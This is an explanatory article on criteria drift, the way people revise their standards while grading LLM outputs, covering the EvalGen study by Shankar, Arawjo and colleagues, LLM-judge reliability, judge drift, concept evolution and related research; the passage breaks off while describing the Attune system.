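# Criteria drift: Ian Arawjo and co-authors on why people revise their standards while grading LLM outputs

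## How LLM outputs are graded, and the tool that led to the idea

Criteria drift happens when grading the outputs of a large language model (LLM) changes the grader's standards. People need criteria to grade, but they work out and revise those criteria by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named the pattern in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests for LLM outputs, and noticed the drift while watching nine practitioners use it.

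### Why developers grade, and who does the grading

Much commercial use of LLMs is repetitive. A developer writes a prompt with a gap in it, and software fills the gap with one input after another. For example, each input might be a product's details and customer reviews, from which the model writes a sales description. A prompt, or a chain of prompts, run over many inputs in this way is an LLM pipeline. A prompt that works on three products can fail on the fourth. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SPADE*, give the example of a streaming service whose pipeline writes each user a note recommending a film. The developer tests it and finds notes that mention films the user never watched or bring up the user's race. Adding "Don't reference race in your answer" to the prompt helps, but the model may still break the instruction on some inputs, and nobody can predict which, so somebody has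 to check the outputs.

Grading also shows developers whether a change improved their system. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, teams without systematic evaluations learn of faults from user complaints and cannot tell a real decline from noise. When a stronger model comes out, they need weeks to test it, while teams with evaluations can switch in days.

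A criterion is a quality that an output should have, stated in ordinary language, such as "no links" or "nothing negative about the product". An assertion is a true/false test that implements a criterion. It may be code, such as a function that searches the text for a web address, or a prompt for an LLM to check whether the description contains anything negative. An LLM that grades LLM outputs in this way is an LLM judge, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "LLM evaluator" in the literature.

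Human readers give the most trustworthy grades, but they are slow and expensive, and a single round of testing can involve hundreds or thousands of outputs. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but as Anthropic points out, it is brittle because it rejects good answers that don't match the expected pattern. Developers use LLM judges for the many criteria, such as tone or conciseness, that are hard to put into code and too laborious to check by hand. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, an October 2026 evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

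The judge, however, is also an LLM and has the same faults. In 2023, for example, researchers at MIT posted a preprint claiming that GPT-4 could ace the university's electrical engineering and computer science exam. Within hours, critics pointed out that the study had relied on GPT-4 to grade itself.

Models have improved greatly since then, but LLM judges still need checking. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the frontier models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, judges pick the better of two answers, and their choices are compared with experts' preferences. The best judge agreed with the experts on 84.9% of the pairs that the experts had not called a tie, but its Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.51. The same judge reached a kappa of 0.84 on JudgeBench, whose items have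 objectively correct answers. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that judges are better at assessing correctness than taste.

Consistency is also no substitute for agreement with people. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but still clearly favored answers based on their position in the pair. The once notorious preference for longer answers has largely gone away, since none of the 21 judges showed more than a trace of it.

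A judge that passes or fails one output at a time can't be biased by the order of outputs, but it can be biased by the sample verdicts in its prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the experimenters kept the answers fixed and varied only those verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated measured accuracy on one question-answering benchmark by 26.8 points. An equal skew towards rejection did not have this effect. A developer who never compared the judge's verdicts with human grades would see a high score and no sign that it was inflated.

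An LLM can also write the criteria, but they may sound right and test the wrong thing. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that a model that lacks knowledge of a technology will produce plausible checks that pass code using the wrong patterns. Someone who knows the correct patterns has to supply them.

### Arawjo, ChainForge and the authorship of the paper

Ian Arawjo is an assistant professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and an associate member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems and how to design for them. According to Mila's *Ian Arawjo* page, he has a doctorate in information science from Cornell, wrote his dissertation on programming as a social and cultural practice, and uses methods ranging from ethnographic fieldwork to building software and testing it on users. He created ChainForge,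 the program EvalGen runs on.

He is also the last of five authors on *Who Validates the Validators?*, after Shreya Shankar, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Björn Hartmann and Aditya Parameswaran, all four at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, that October. It describes "a phenomenon we dub criteria drift", and all five share the credit.

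ChainForge supplied part of the motivation as well as the software. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source visual toolkit that lets users send many variants of a prompt to several models and compare the responses without writing a program. The paper is dated September 2023 and came out at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. From laboratory sessions and interviews, the researchers identified three ways of working: opportunistic exploration, limited evaluation and iterative refinement.

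People in the limited evaluation mode have moved past casual experimentation and are "prototyping an evaluation". They set up some automatic scoring, look at what it does and adjust it, but they have trouble going further. As Shankar and colleagues summarise the finding, even software developers and machine-learning academics struggled to scale up their tests, and seemed to generalise from a handful of outputs even when an automated pipeline was already in place to show them more. EvalGen was an attempt to help people at this stage.

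### How EvalGen works

Users open EvalGen from a button in ChainForge once they have a prompt and a batch of outputs. They can start by having an LLM infer criteria from the prompt, writing criteria by hand, or grading at least five outputs before thinking about criteria.

All three routes lead to a screen of suggested criteria, which GPT-4 wrote in the original system. The user can reword or delete these, add others, and choose whether code or an LLM judge checks each one. For the product descriptions, "no links" obviously suits code and "nothing negative" suits a judge.

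When the user presses the "Implement It" button, GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. Shankar and colleagues give two reasons for this in the preprint. A criterion in plain English can be read in many ways, so writing several assertions makes it more likely that one matches what the user meant. LLM-written code also sometimes fails to run because it calls a function that does not exist. EvalGen runs each candidate on the outputs as soon as it arrives and discards the obviously broken ones.

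All this takes minutes, and EvalGen uses the wait to collect grades from the user. It shows one output at a time, with its prompt and input, and asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen collects grades for only some outputs because users who graded every output, which is the only way to be sure that the assertions agreed with them, would no longer need the assertions.

EvalGen users grade each output as a whole with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The tool takes a thumbs-up to mean that the output meets every criterion, so any candidate that fails that output drops in the ranking. A thumbs-down is harder to use because a description may fail on length but meet the criterion for links. The authors accepted this noisy signal because grading each criterion separately would have taken users much longer. The published version of the tool also lets users write a comment on why an output is bad.

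Because the user grades so few outputs, it matters which ones they see. EvalGen keeps a running estimate of how often outputs pass each assertion. It treats an output as more suspect for failing an assertion that most outputs pass than for failing one that nearly all outputs fail. It ranks the outputs by how suspect they look, then alternates between the top and bottom of the ranking, which is meant to give the user a balanced mix of good and bad outputs. When the authors simulated sessions of 16 grades, choosing outputs at random gave results that varied widely between trials. They do not claim that alternating is the best policy.

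Once the user stops grading, EvalGen picks, for each criterion, the candidate assertion that agrees best with the grades. It can exclude candidates that fail too many good outputs. A "report card" then shows how well each chosen assertion, and the set as a whole, matches the user's grades. The user can then run the assertions on the ungraded outputs.

### The measures of agreement

The report card is based on two measures that EvalGen adopted from SPADE, and the paper combines them into a third. For all three, an output counts as failed if at least one assertion in the set fails it.

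- Coverage = (outputs graded bad that at least one assertion fails) ÷ (all outputs graded bad)
- False failure rate = (outputs graded good that at least one assertion fails) ÷ (all outputs graded good)
- Alignment score = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

The alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. A harmonic mean is low when either of its parts is low, so a set of assertions can't score well by failing every output or passing every output. Failing every output gives perfect coverage but a false failure rate of 1, and passing every output gives zero coverage, so both score 0. "Alignment" here means agreement with one person's grades, not whether a model has good values.

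On the product descriptions, EvalGen's assertions had a coverage of 0.73 and a false failure rate of 0.39. The harmonic mean of 0.73 and 0.61 (one minus the false failure rate) is 0.665. The paper reports 66.46%.

An output fails if it fails any one assertion, so adding an assertion can never lower the false failure rate. The new assertion may catch more bad outputs, or it may only reject more good ones. A short list of well-chosen assertions is therefore better than a long one, and the authors set out to test this.

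### The comparison with SPADE

SPADE, the comparison system in this test, chooses criteria without a person's help. It reads the versions of a developer's prompt, assuming that each added instruction responds to a fault the developer noticed. If a new version forbids mentioning sensitive attributes, for example, SPADE has GPT-4 turn that instruction into a criterion and then into Python functions. A few revisions can yield more than 50 candidate functions, many of them near-duplicates. SPADE then uses outputs that the developer has labelled good or bad to search for the smallest set of functions that reaches a required coverage without exceeding a permitted false failure rate.

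Shankar and colleagues ran SPADE and EvalGen on two pipelines. The medical pipeline extracted six kinds of information, such as symptoms and new medications, from 84 records of doctor-patient conversations, and had to leave out anything that could identify the patient. The product pipeline wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the outputs, and two of the authors graded all of them. SPADE received every grade, while EvalGen received 16 per pipeline, about as many as a user might give in one sitting. The authors chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, three for the medical pipeline and four for the product pipeline.

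| Pipeline and system | Outputs graded bad | Assertions | Coverage | False failure rate | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 27 of 84 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48% |
| Medical, SPADE | 27 of 84 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48% |
| Product, EvalGen | 49 of 100 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66% |
| Product, SPADE | 49 of 100 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54% |

EvalGen matched SPADE's performance with three assertions instead of five, and did better with four than SPADE did with nine. Some of SPADE's extra assertions tested things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical summaries. Others were naive, such as a function that tried to catch negative product descriptions by looking for phrases like "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen instead used an LLM judge that checked whether the description stayed positive throughout.

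These results are still weak in absolute terms. With a coverage of 0.33, both systems missed about 18 of the 27 bad medical outputs, in a pipeline where leaked personal information was a common fault. In the product pipeline, EvalGen's assertions rejected roughly 20 of the 51 good descriptions. The authors first limited the false failure rate to 10%, but had to raise the limit to 40% before SPADE could find any workable set of assertions for that pipeline.

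The table also makes the comparison look cleaner than it is. The two systems differ in how they select assertions as well as in where the criteria come from, so the advantage on the products can't be attributed to human criteria alone. The people who wrote EvalGen's criteria were on the same team as those who graded the outputs, which can only have helped. The authors call the exercise a sanity check on their code. It dates from the era of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages don't show how well a current model would write the same assertions.

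The test was easier than real use in one respect. The authors had settled their criteria before EvalGen wrote any assertions, and they treated their grades as fixed and correct, while the nine practitioners had to decide what they wanted as they graded.

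## What criteria drift is, and what it is not

Shankar and colleagues recruited the nine practitioners through a Twitter post addressed to anyone interested in "who validates the validators". They accepted the first nine respondents who could code and had built LLM pipelines for companies or products. The group included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and independent consultants.

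### The study

Confidentiality agreements might have kept participants from showing their own pipelines, so everyone got the same task, adapted from a real one. GPT-3.5-Turbo read 100 tweets, extracted up to three well-known entities from each, such as people or brands, and wrote a sentence about each entity. The prompt instructed it to choose only entities found in a knowledge base like Wikipedia and to skip hashtags. Participants could change any of this. Three edited the prompt, and one of them switched to sentiment analysis.

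Each Zoom session lasted 45 to 75 minutes. The participant had up to 40 minutes to build assertions with EvalGen while thinking aloud, then answered open questions for about ten minutes. The researchers analysed the transcripts and their notes with open and axial coding, a standard qualitative method. They labelled individual sentences, grouped the labels into themes for each participant, and then merged the themes across all nine participants. This method is good for finding unexpected patterns, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

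Six participants began by having EvalGen suggest criteria, and a seventh wrote one criterion before doing the same. The other two, P4 and P9, chose to grade five to ten outputs before seeing any suggestions. Participants typically deleted some suggested criteria and added one or two of their own. They then graded outputs while EvalGen wrote its assertions. Some graded for as long as ten minutes, and others stopped after ten grades.

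### How grading changed the criteria

Many participants were unsure of their grades. Five of them (P2, P5, P7, P8 and P9) said things like "I guess" and "sure" in a questioning tone as they clicked. Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but found those criteria partly by explaining what was wrong with the bad ones. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," P7 said.

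People got around this by starting with a rough criterion and revising it when it gave a verdict they didn't like. The authors saw two kinds of revision, both in the same five participants (P2, P5, P6, P8 and P9):

- **Adding a criterion.** The participant met a new type of bad output and wanted a criterion to cover it. EvalGen made this awkward, since they had to wait for all the candidate assertions to finish running, click past the report card and start a new round.
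- **Reinterpreting a criterion.** The participant kept a criterion but changed what it meant, to fit the way the model was behaving.

In the clearest case of reinterpretation, P2 and P8 both had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied from output to output, both wanted the criterion to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

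This makes some of the earlier grades wrong. An output with two proper nouns and one common noun is bad under "all" and good under "most". Unless the person regrades the earlier outputs, EvalGen will match its assertions to grades based on two different standards. According to the preprint, several participants realised they needed to change earlier grades and were glad that EvalGen let them.

Twice, P8 did the opposite and applied a standard that P8 no longer held. To be consistent with previous grades, P8 gave an output a bad grade without believing that it was bad. The authors call this "good labeling practice, perhaps, but not good for alignment".

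The hashtag case is messier because participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags but didn't all mean the same thing by it. If an output included #Nike, P5 did not want Nike extracted at all, while P9 wanted it extracted without the hash sign. Both got the same code, which checked whether the output contained a hash sign. Its results matched P9's grades but not P5's. More grading would not have helped P5, because every candidate assertion was based on a similar misreading of the criterion.

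The difference between P5 and P9 is a disagreement between two people. Shankar and colleagues say that P5's side can also be viewed as criteria drift, since P5 could only refine the criterion after grading several outputs. P7 faced the same question after noticing that some outputs kept hashtags such as #justdoit while others turned #Nike into Nike, and began to rethink the criterion. This looks like another case of reinterpreting a criterion, but Shankar and colleagues don't list P7 among the five participants who did so. The count of five is therefore best read as approximate.

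Both participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria valued doing so. P9 had picked the option because it seemed to require the least thinking, but Shankar and colleagues report in the preprint that P9 ended up finding "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". P2, who had not graded first, thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. Even after grading first, P9 was one of the five participants who went on to add and reinterpret criteria.

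At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they felt the assertions aligned with their grades. From P1 to P9, the ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, an average of 3.8. The preprint attributed the low confidence mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria, but the published version omits that sentence. The ratings give this explanation little support. The five participants whose criteria drifted gave an average of 4.0, against 3.5 for the other four, though with so few people neither average means much. Participants also had other reasons to be dissatisfied. P3, P5, P7 and P9 were confused that their grades seemed to have little effect on some assertions, and several participants did not trust their own grades on criteria such as word count, which code can check better than a person can.

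### Other reasons why grades and scores change

Grades and scores also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's criteria, and a developer who sees only the numbers can easily mistake these changes for criteria drift.

| What happened | What changes | What stays fixed | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria drift | A person's criteria, as a result of grading | The outputs already graded | On regrading, the person reverses the grades that the new criterion affects, and can say why |
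| Careless or inconsistent grading | A person's grades | That person's criteria | On regrading, grades flip in both directions and no change of criterion explains them |
| Disagreement between people | The grades, depending on who gives them | Each person's own criteria | Each person repeats their own grades, but the two sets differ |
| Judge drift | An LLM judge's scoring | The person's criteria and a saved set of outputs | The judge scores the saved outputs differently, while the person grades them as before |
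| A change in the model under test | The outputs | The criteria and the judge | Scores change on new outputs but not on saved ones |

Inconsistent grading is the hardest of these to rule out because everyone does some of it. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that people labelling text contradicted their own earlier answers in four language tasks. It also points out that researchers routinely report agreement between annotators but rarely report whether each annotator gives the same answer when labelling the same item again.

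Regrading can separate noise from a change of criteria if the experimenters also record how people reach their verdicts. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without warning them that they would see it again. The ratings of overall quality were only moderately repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is an exact match. A single person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a scale of 0 to 10 to be confidently counted as a real change of opinion. But the participants also rated each idea on eight dimensions, including originality and clarity, and the weight these carried in the overall ratings stayed stable.

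Despite the title, Zhang and colleagues observed something closer to noise, or perhaps shifting leniency, than to criteria drift. But their design could not have caught every kind of criteria drift, because the experimenters supplied all eight dimensions and nobody could add another.

It therefore helps to ask people for their reasons as well as their grades. P2 could explain that "all" had become "most", so the old grades that should flip from bad to good are those for outputs where most but not all of the entities are proper nouns. Someone who was merely tired would not produce this pattern. The test does rely on people grading honestly the second time, because a grader who tries to stay consistent, as P8 did, will appear not to have changed their standards.

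People can disagree without changing their criteria over time. One participant in the EvalGen study preferred that the model extract "Nike" rather than "Nike Shoes", while another was satisfied with "Nike Shoes", and both could have held those views from the start. Disagreement is not a sign of carelessness either. In *Revolt*, a paper on paying crowds of online workers to label data, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue that incomplete or ambiguous guidelines lead people to interpret the same concept differently. Screening out poor workers does not fix this and can discard honest work.

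### Judge drift and changes in the model

Companies often have an LLM judge score their product's outputs continuously, and investigate when the average falls. But the judge is usually a model that another company runs and can update without notice, so a lower score may mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which. Before monitoring starts, the team reserves a fixed set of outputs with human grades, called anchors. The current judge regularly rescores them alongside the new outputs. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed.

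The method uses two alarms, one for falling scores on new outputs and one for a changed gap on the anchors. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of outputs after the other alarm. Li tested it by giving a judge a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered its scores on most qualities much as a worse product would have. The test used 200 anchors, with one rescored for every five new outputs. On a dataset of assistant responses, the method correctly identified the judge in 110 of the 120 runs in which the judge had changed, and wrongly attributed the change to the product alone in the other ten. The method can fail with too few anchors. In a separate test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, using 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

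Anchors do not detect criteria drift, however, because the human grades on them are frozen. If a developer decides that "most" entities should be proper nouns instead of "all", neither the old grades nor the judge changes, so no alarm goes off. If the developer then rewrites the judge's prompt to match the new criterion, the anchors may well indicate judge drift, even though the judge now agrees more closely with the developer. Li acknowledges that the method assumes the human labels remain a valid reference, and that the team has to refresh the anchors if the human standard changes. For criteria drift, that means having the person grade them again.

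A change in the model under test is easier to recognise, provided the team has kept some old outputs. If the same judge scores those the same as before but scores the new outputs lower, the model's outputs have probably got worse. But a new model can also set off criteria drift by making mistakes nobody has seen before. Shankar and colleagues suggest that users may need to regrade or rethink their criteria whenever the outputs change. The old outputs are still useful when the model and the criteria change together, because a new model can't be the reason someone now fails an output they passed last month.

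### Concept evolution

People who label data for machine learning ran into much the same thing a decade earlier. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) called changes in a person's idea of the category they are labelling for "concept evolution". *Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of someone collecting web pages about gardening who at first includes the pages of botanical gardens, later decides they don't belong, and then has to relabel them all.

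This older work also has better quantitative evidence than the EvalGen study. In the keynote talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) describes nine machine-learning experts who labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7% of the time. For six of the nine, the labels changed significantly on a test of symmetry, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. Random slips should roughly cancel out, so a lopsided result suggests the person's standard had changed, though it can't show whether they had redefined the category or simply become stricter.

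As a remedy, Kulesza and colleagues let people sort items into groups within each category, tag the groups, and move a whole group when they changed their minds. People who worked this way revised their labels more often and ended up labelling more consistently.

Criteria drift resembles concept evolution in that a person's standard changes while the items already labelled stay the same, and the labels alone would not show which of the two had happened. They differ in what people are labelling. Web pages exist whether or not anyone trains a classifier on them, while LLM outputs come from a system that the developer is still adjusting and whose failings they may decide to accept. Removing botanical gardens from "gardening" clarifies what the category means, whereas relaxing "all" to "most" after seeing what GPT-3.5-Turbo could manage seems at least partly to lower the standard to suit the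 model. Adding a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output is very close to concept evolution. *Who Validates the Validators?* does not cite the 2014 paper, and the part of its finding that seems most clearly new is that people adjust their criteria to what the model can do.

### The looser use of the term

Some practitioners now use "criteria drift" for any gap between what an automatic evaluator rewards and what users want. In the conference talk *Your Evals Are Meaningless (And Here's How to Fix Them)*, Sharma (2025), a co-founder of the evaluation company HoneyHive, describes a startup that built product recommendations for e-commerce sites. Its evaluator checked for relevance and the test results looked good, but users complained after launch because the checks had put too much weight on keywords and too little on whether the product met the request. Sharma also describes a judge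 that became inconsistent when the underlying model changed.

Neither is criteria drift in the original sense. The startup's rubric was wrong for its users from the beginning, and the inconsistent judge shows judge drift. Researchers closer to the original work have kept the narrower meaning. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes three of the original paper's five authors, applies the term to users who "discover and iterate on criteria through engaging with LLM outputs".

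These problems have different fixes. A team with an unsuitable rubric should rewrite it, and a team whose judge keeps changing should pin it to one version if it can. Neither step helps a person whose own criteria have changed, who needs to go back over the old grades. Sharma mainly recommends that teams keep measuring how well the judge agrees with domain experts. This can reveal any of these problems if the experts keep grading, but a fall in agreement won't show which one the team has.

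## Can criteria be fixed before seeing outputs?

Shankar and colleagues saw five of nine practitioners revise their criteria while grading, and drew a much bolder conclusion. As Shankar and colleagues put it in the preprint, criteria drift implies that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria" before people judge outputs. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People revise their criteria while grading.
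2. Some of these revisions respond to the particular outputs they happen to see.
3. New outputs keep coming, because inputs vary and developers change prompts and models.
4. So nobody can completely determine the criteria beforehand, and the criteria may never settle.

This conclusion makes a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a list of criteria written in advance will be incomplete. Step 1 alone supports this, provided that other people behave like these five. The strong claim is that some criteria depend on the outputs, so the same person would form different criteria after seeing different outputs. This requires step 2, and the outputs must do more than remind people of things they already cared about. The prediction that criteria may never settle also requires step 3, and new outputs must keep differing in ways that matter to the person grading.

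If only the weak claim is true, a developer can read a good sample of outputs, fill the gaps in the list and be mostly finished. The strong claim would mean there was no complete list to find. Shankar and colleagues vary in how firmly they make the strong claim. They write in the abstract that some criteria "appear dependent" on the outputs, but in the introduction that criteria are dependent on them. One of their more persuasive examples is length. The acceptable length of an answer can depend on how long the other answers are, so a developer who has seen none of them can only guess at a limit.

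### Teachers and judges

Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often update their rubrics while marking to reflect common errors. This is good evidence for the weak claim but little evidence for the strong one, since a teacher who adds a two-point deduction for an unforeseen mistake usually hasn't changed their mind about the right answer.

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) also makes this argument, more thoroughly, about education. Sadler criticised giving university students a fixed list of criteria and then grading their work only against that list when the work has no single right answer, as with essays, designs and clinical consultations. He calls such grading schemes indeterminate, meaning that their own criteria and rules cannot produce a fully valid grade for every piece of work. More information would clarify a vague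 criterion, but it would not remove indeterminacy.

Sadler gives several reasons for this. Any list of criteria is a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists, and the collection could have been longer. Sooner or later a marker meets an essay whose most important quality is missing from the list. Sadler calls such a quality an "emergent" criterion. Other qualities are hard or impossible to put into words, and people learn to recognise them only through experience. Markers also work out part of what a criterion means by applying it to students' work, so criteria that looked distinct in the list start to overlap. This last reason comes closest to what P2 and P8 did when they reinterpreted their proper-noun criterion.

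Sadler relies on conversations with academics and earlier research into judgment, not on an experiment. His argument supports the weak claim much better than the strong one. He assumes for the sake of argument that each piece of work has a "true" grade, which a list of criteria captures badly, and he treats it as a fault when markers grow more lenient or more severe while working through a pile. On that view, a marker who starts by demanding "all" and ends by accepting "most" may simply have become more lenient.

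Changing criteria during grading is easier to justify for LLM outputs than for student work. A university that publishes its criteria implicitly promises students that it will mark by them, and a marker who brings in an emergent criterion breaks that promise. Developers grading GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs have made no such promise, so they can change the criteria whenever they like, as long as they also apply the new ones to the outputs they have already graded.

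Sadler also exempts some open-ended work from the argument. If students design a method for solving a class of problems, and it will be judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases, the teacher can set a complete list of criteria beforehand. The same should be true of some LLM pipelines, such as one that converts dates into a standard format. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a claim about LLM outputs in general. For less clear-cut tasks, Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a list is sufficient: nobody should be able to find or create outstanding work that fails to excel on every criterion, or mediocre work that is strong on all of them.

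The legal analogy came from a participant's remark that people "know a bad output when they see it". Shankar and colleagues connect this to Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in a 1964 US Supreme Court obscenity case. They cite courts as a setting where criteria never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. They also cite the law scholar Paul Gewirtz, who argued that subjective judgment need not be irrational and that judges should feel able to say "This is the best I can do now".

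Stewart's remark fits the argument less well than it seems to, because someone who knows obscenity on sight but can't define it may still have a stable standard. Stewart's later change of position is more relevant. *Potter Stewart and "I Know It When I See It"*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recounts that nine years after the remark, Stewart joined the dissent in *Miller v. California*. The dissenters would have protected pornography outright, at least where no minors or unwilling viewers were involved, largely because they considered the existing tests too vague. The post links Stewart's change of position to the cases that had come before the court in the meantime. If that is right, seeing more cases changed Stewart's view, but it led Stewart to give up on the test instead of refining it. Gewirtz's point is about how judges ought to think about their decisions, so it can't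 show whether criteria settle.

### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied the question more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria before seeing any outputs (a priori criteria) and again afterwards (a posteriori criteria). The lay users had all previously had help from a dietitian, tutor or teaching assistant. Each participant worked through three scenarios in either nutrition or mathematics. One nutrition scenario called for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and one mathematics scenario called for a hint for a student partway through an algebra problem.

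For each scenario, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then spent about fifteen minutes reading three outputs, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and refining their criteria or adding new ones. Five LLMs also wrote criteria from the prompt and revised them after receiving the same outputs.

The number of criteria was similar in both phases, but the experts wrote about different things. These are some of the averages for the two groups of experts:

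| Experts | Subject of the criteria | Written before seeing outputs | Added or refined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians | Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Dietitians | Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Dietitians | Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians | Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics teachers | Understandable output | 0.2 | 0.2 |
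| Mathematics teachers | Visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics teachers | Reasoning and justification | 5.6 | 4.6 |

The last column counts only criteria that people added or refined after seeing outputs. It falls from 2.6 to 0.6 because dietitians had already written down their criteria on follow-up questions and had little to add, not because they deleted them.

The dietitians' results support the weak claim. Before seeing outputs, none wrote a criterion about whether the answer was understandable, but afterwards it was one of their main concerns. The mathematics teachers showed no such increase, although they too began to ask for better formatting. With five people in each group, one or two talkative participants could change these averages substantially.

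The experts also identified many of the right criteria in advance. Dietitians specified minimum protein, limits on added sugar and acceptable calorie deficits from the prompt alone. Teachers required the answer to identify the student's exact mistake. Much of what they left out concerned presentation, which is easy to take for granted until an answer gets it wrong.

When people did add criteria about content, they were often correcting the outputs. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended them. Szymanski and colleagues found that the LLMs mostly turned what was already in the outputs into criteria and did not correct it. In one case, an LLM required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

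In another respect the people and the LLMs became more alike, since both wrote criteria describing features of the outputs in front of them. After one output began by calling a product a poor choice for the user, a dietitian wanted answers to state "right away" whether a product was ideal. Experts who had focused on clinical or instructional precision also began to ask for encouragement after reading encouraging outputs.

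### Drift or overfitting

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this was genuine criteria drift and how much was a reaction to the specific outputs. They compare the latter to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. For example, someone who starts requiring bullet points after reading three answers that use them may have discovered what readers need, or may have written a criterion that only fits those three answers.

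Both would count as criteria drift under the original definition. The overfitting question is whether the new criteria are any good. One way to test that would be to check whether people still endorse them after reading new outputs. Szymanski and colleagues did not do this, nor did they test whether the criteria from any of their sources led to more reliable scores.

The study also can't show that the outputs caused the changes, because every person and every LLM saw outputs before revising. Some people might have thought of readability just by rereading the prompt. They had more time in the second phase, and the researchers had asked them to refine or add criteria. A control group that revised without seeing outputs would show how much of the change came from further thought alone. Testing the strong claim would also require comparing similar people who saw different outputs, but in this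 study everyone working on a scenario saw the same three.

Even if outputs cause revisions, they may only bring out a standard that the person already held. A dietitian who bans the paleo diet after seeing an LLM recommend it has probably disapproved of it for years. The proper-noun case is less clear. Sadler describes markers who adjust their scores on separate criteria to match their verdict on the whole essay when the two conflict. P2 may have done something similar, having wanted a useful list of entities all along and first described it poorly as "all proper nouns". In that case only the wording changed, which is compatible with the weak claim but doesn't support the strong one.

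The other explanation is that P2 relaxed the criterion to suit the model. That would be the most direct evidence for the strong claim, but also the most worrying kind of drift, because developers who relax a criterion whenever the model fails it will stop seeing those failures in their tests. Relaxing a criterion can still be sensible, for example when a developer learns that perfect extraction isn't possible and decides that a mostly correct list is good enough to release.

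Sadler distinguishes a criterion, which is a property of the work, from a standard, which is the level of that property the marker requires. P2 and P8 kept the same criterion, being a proper noun, but changed the standard from "all" to "most". Nobody followed them long enough to see whether they would return to "all" with a better model. If they did, that would suggest they had been making allowances for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If they stayed with "most", they had probably changed their minds about what they wanted.

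### Whether criteria settle

Shankar and colleagues anticipate the objection that their participants ran out of time, and that an hour or two of grading might have settled the criteria. They reply that more time would probably not help, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs. But this only follows if graders keep seeing new kinds of output. If a pipeline makes the same few kinds of mistake, a grader could see them all in an afternoon. One short session can show only that criteria change early on. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that participants had too little time for many rounds of revision and that the study did not cover what happens after a pipeline goes into use.

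Chopra and colleagues provide some evidence that lists of criteria can settle quickly. They built Attune, a system that scores texts such as essays or patient notes. An LLM compares the texts in pairs, and Attune uses the results to score them and to derive a list of criteria and rules for turning those criteria into scores. In one session, a lawyer accepted a rule that gave the lowest score to any lease with severe penalties.

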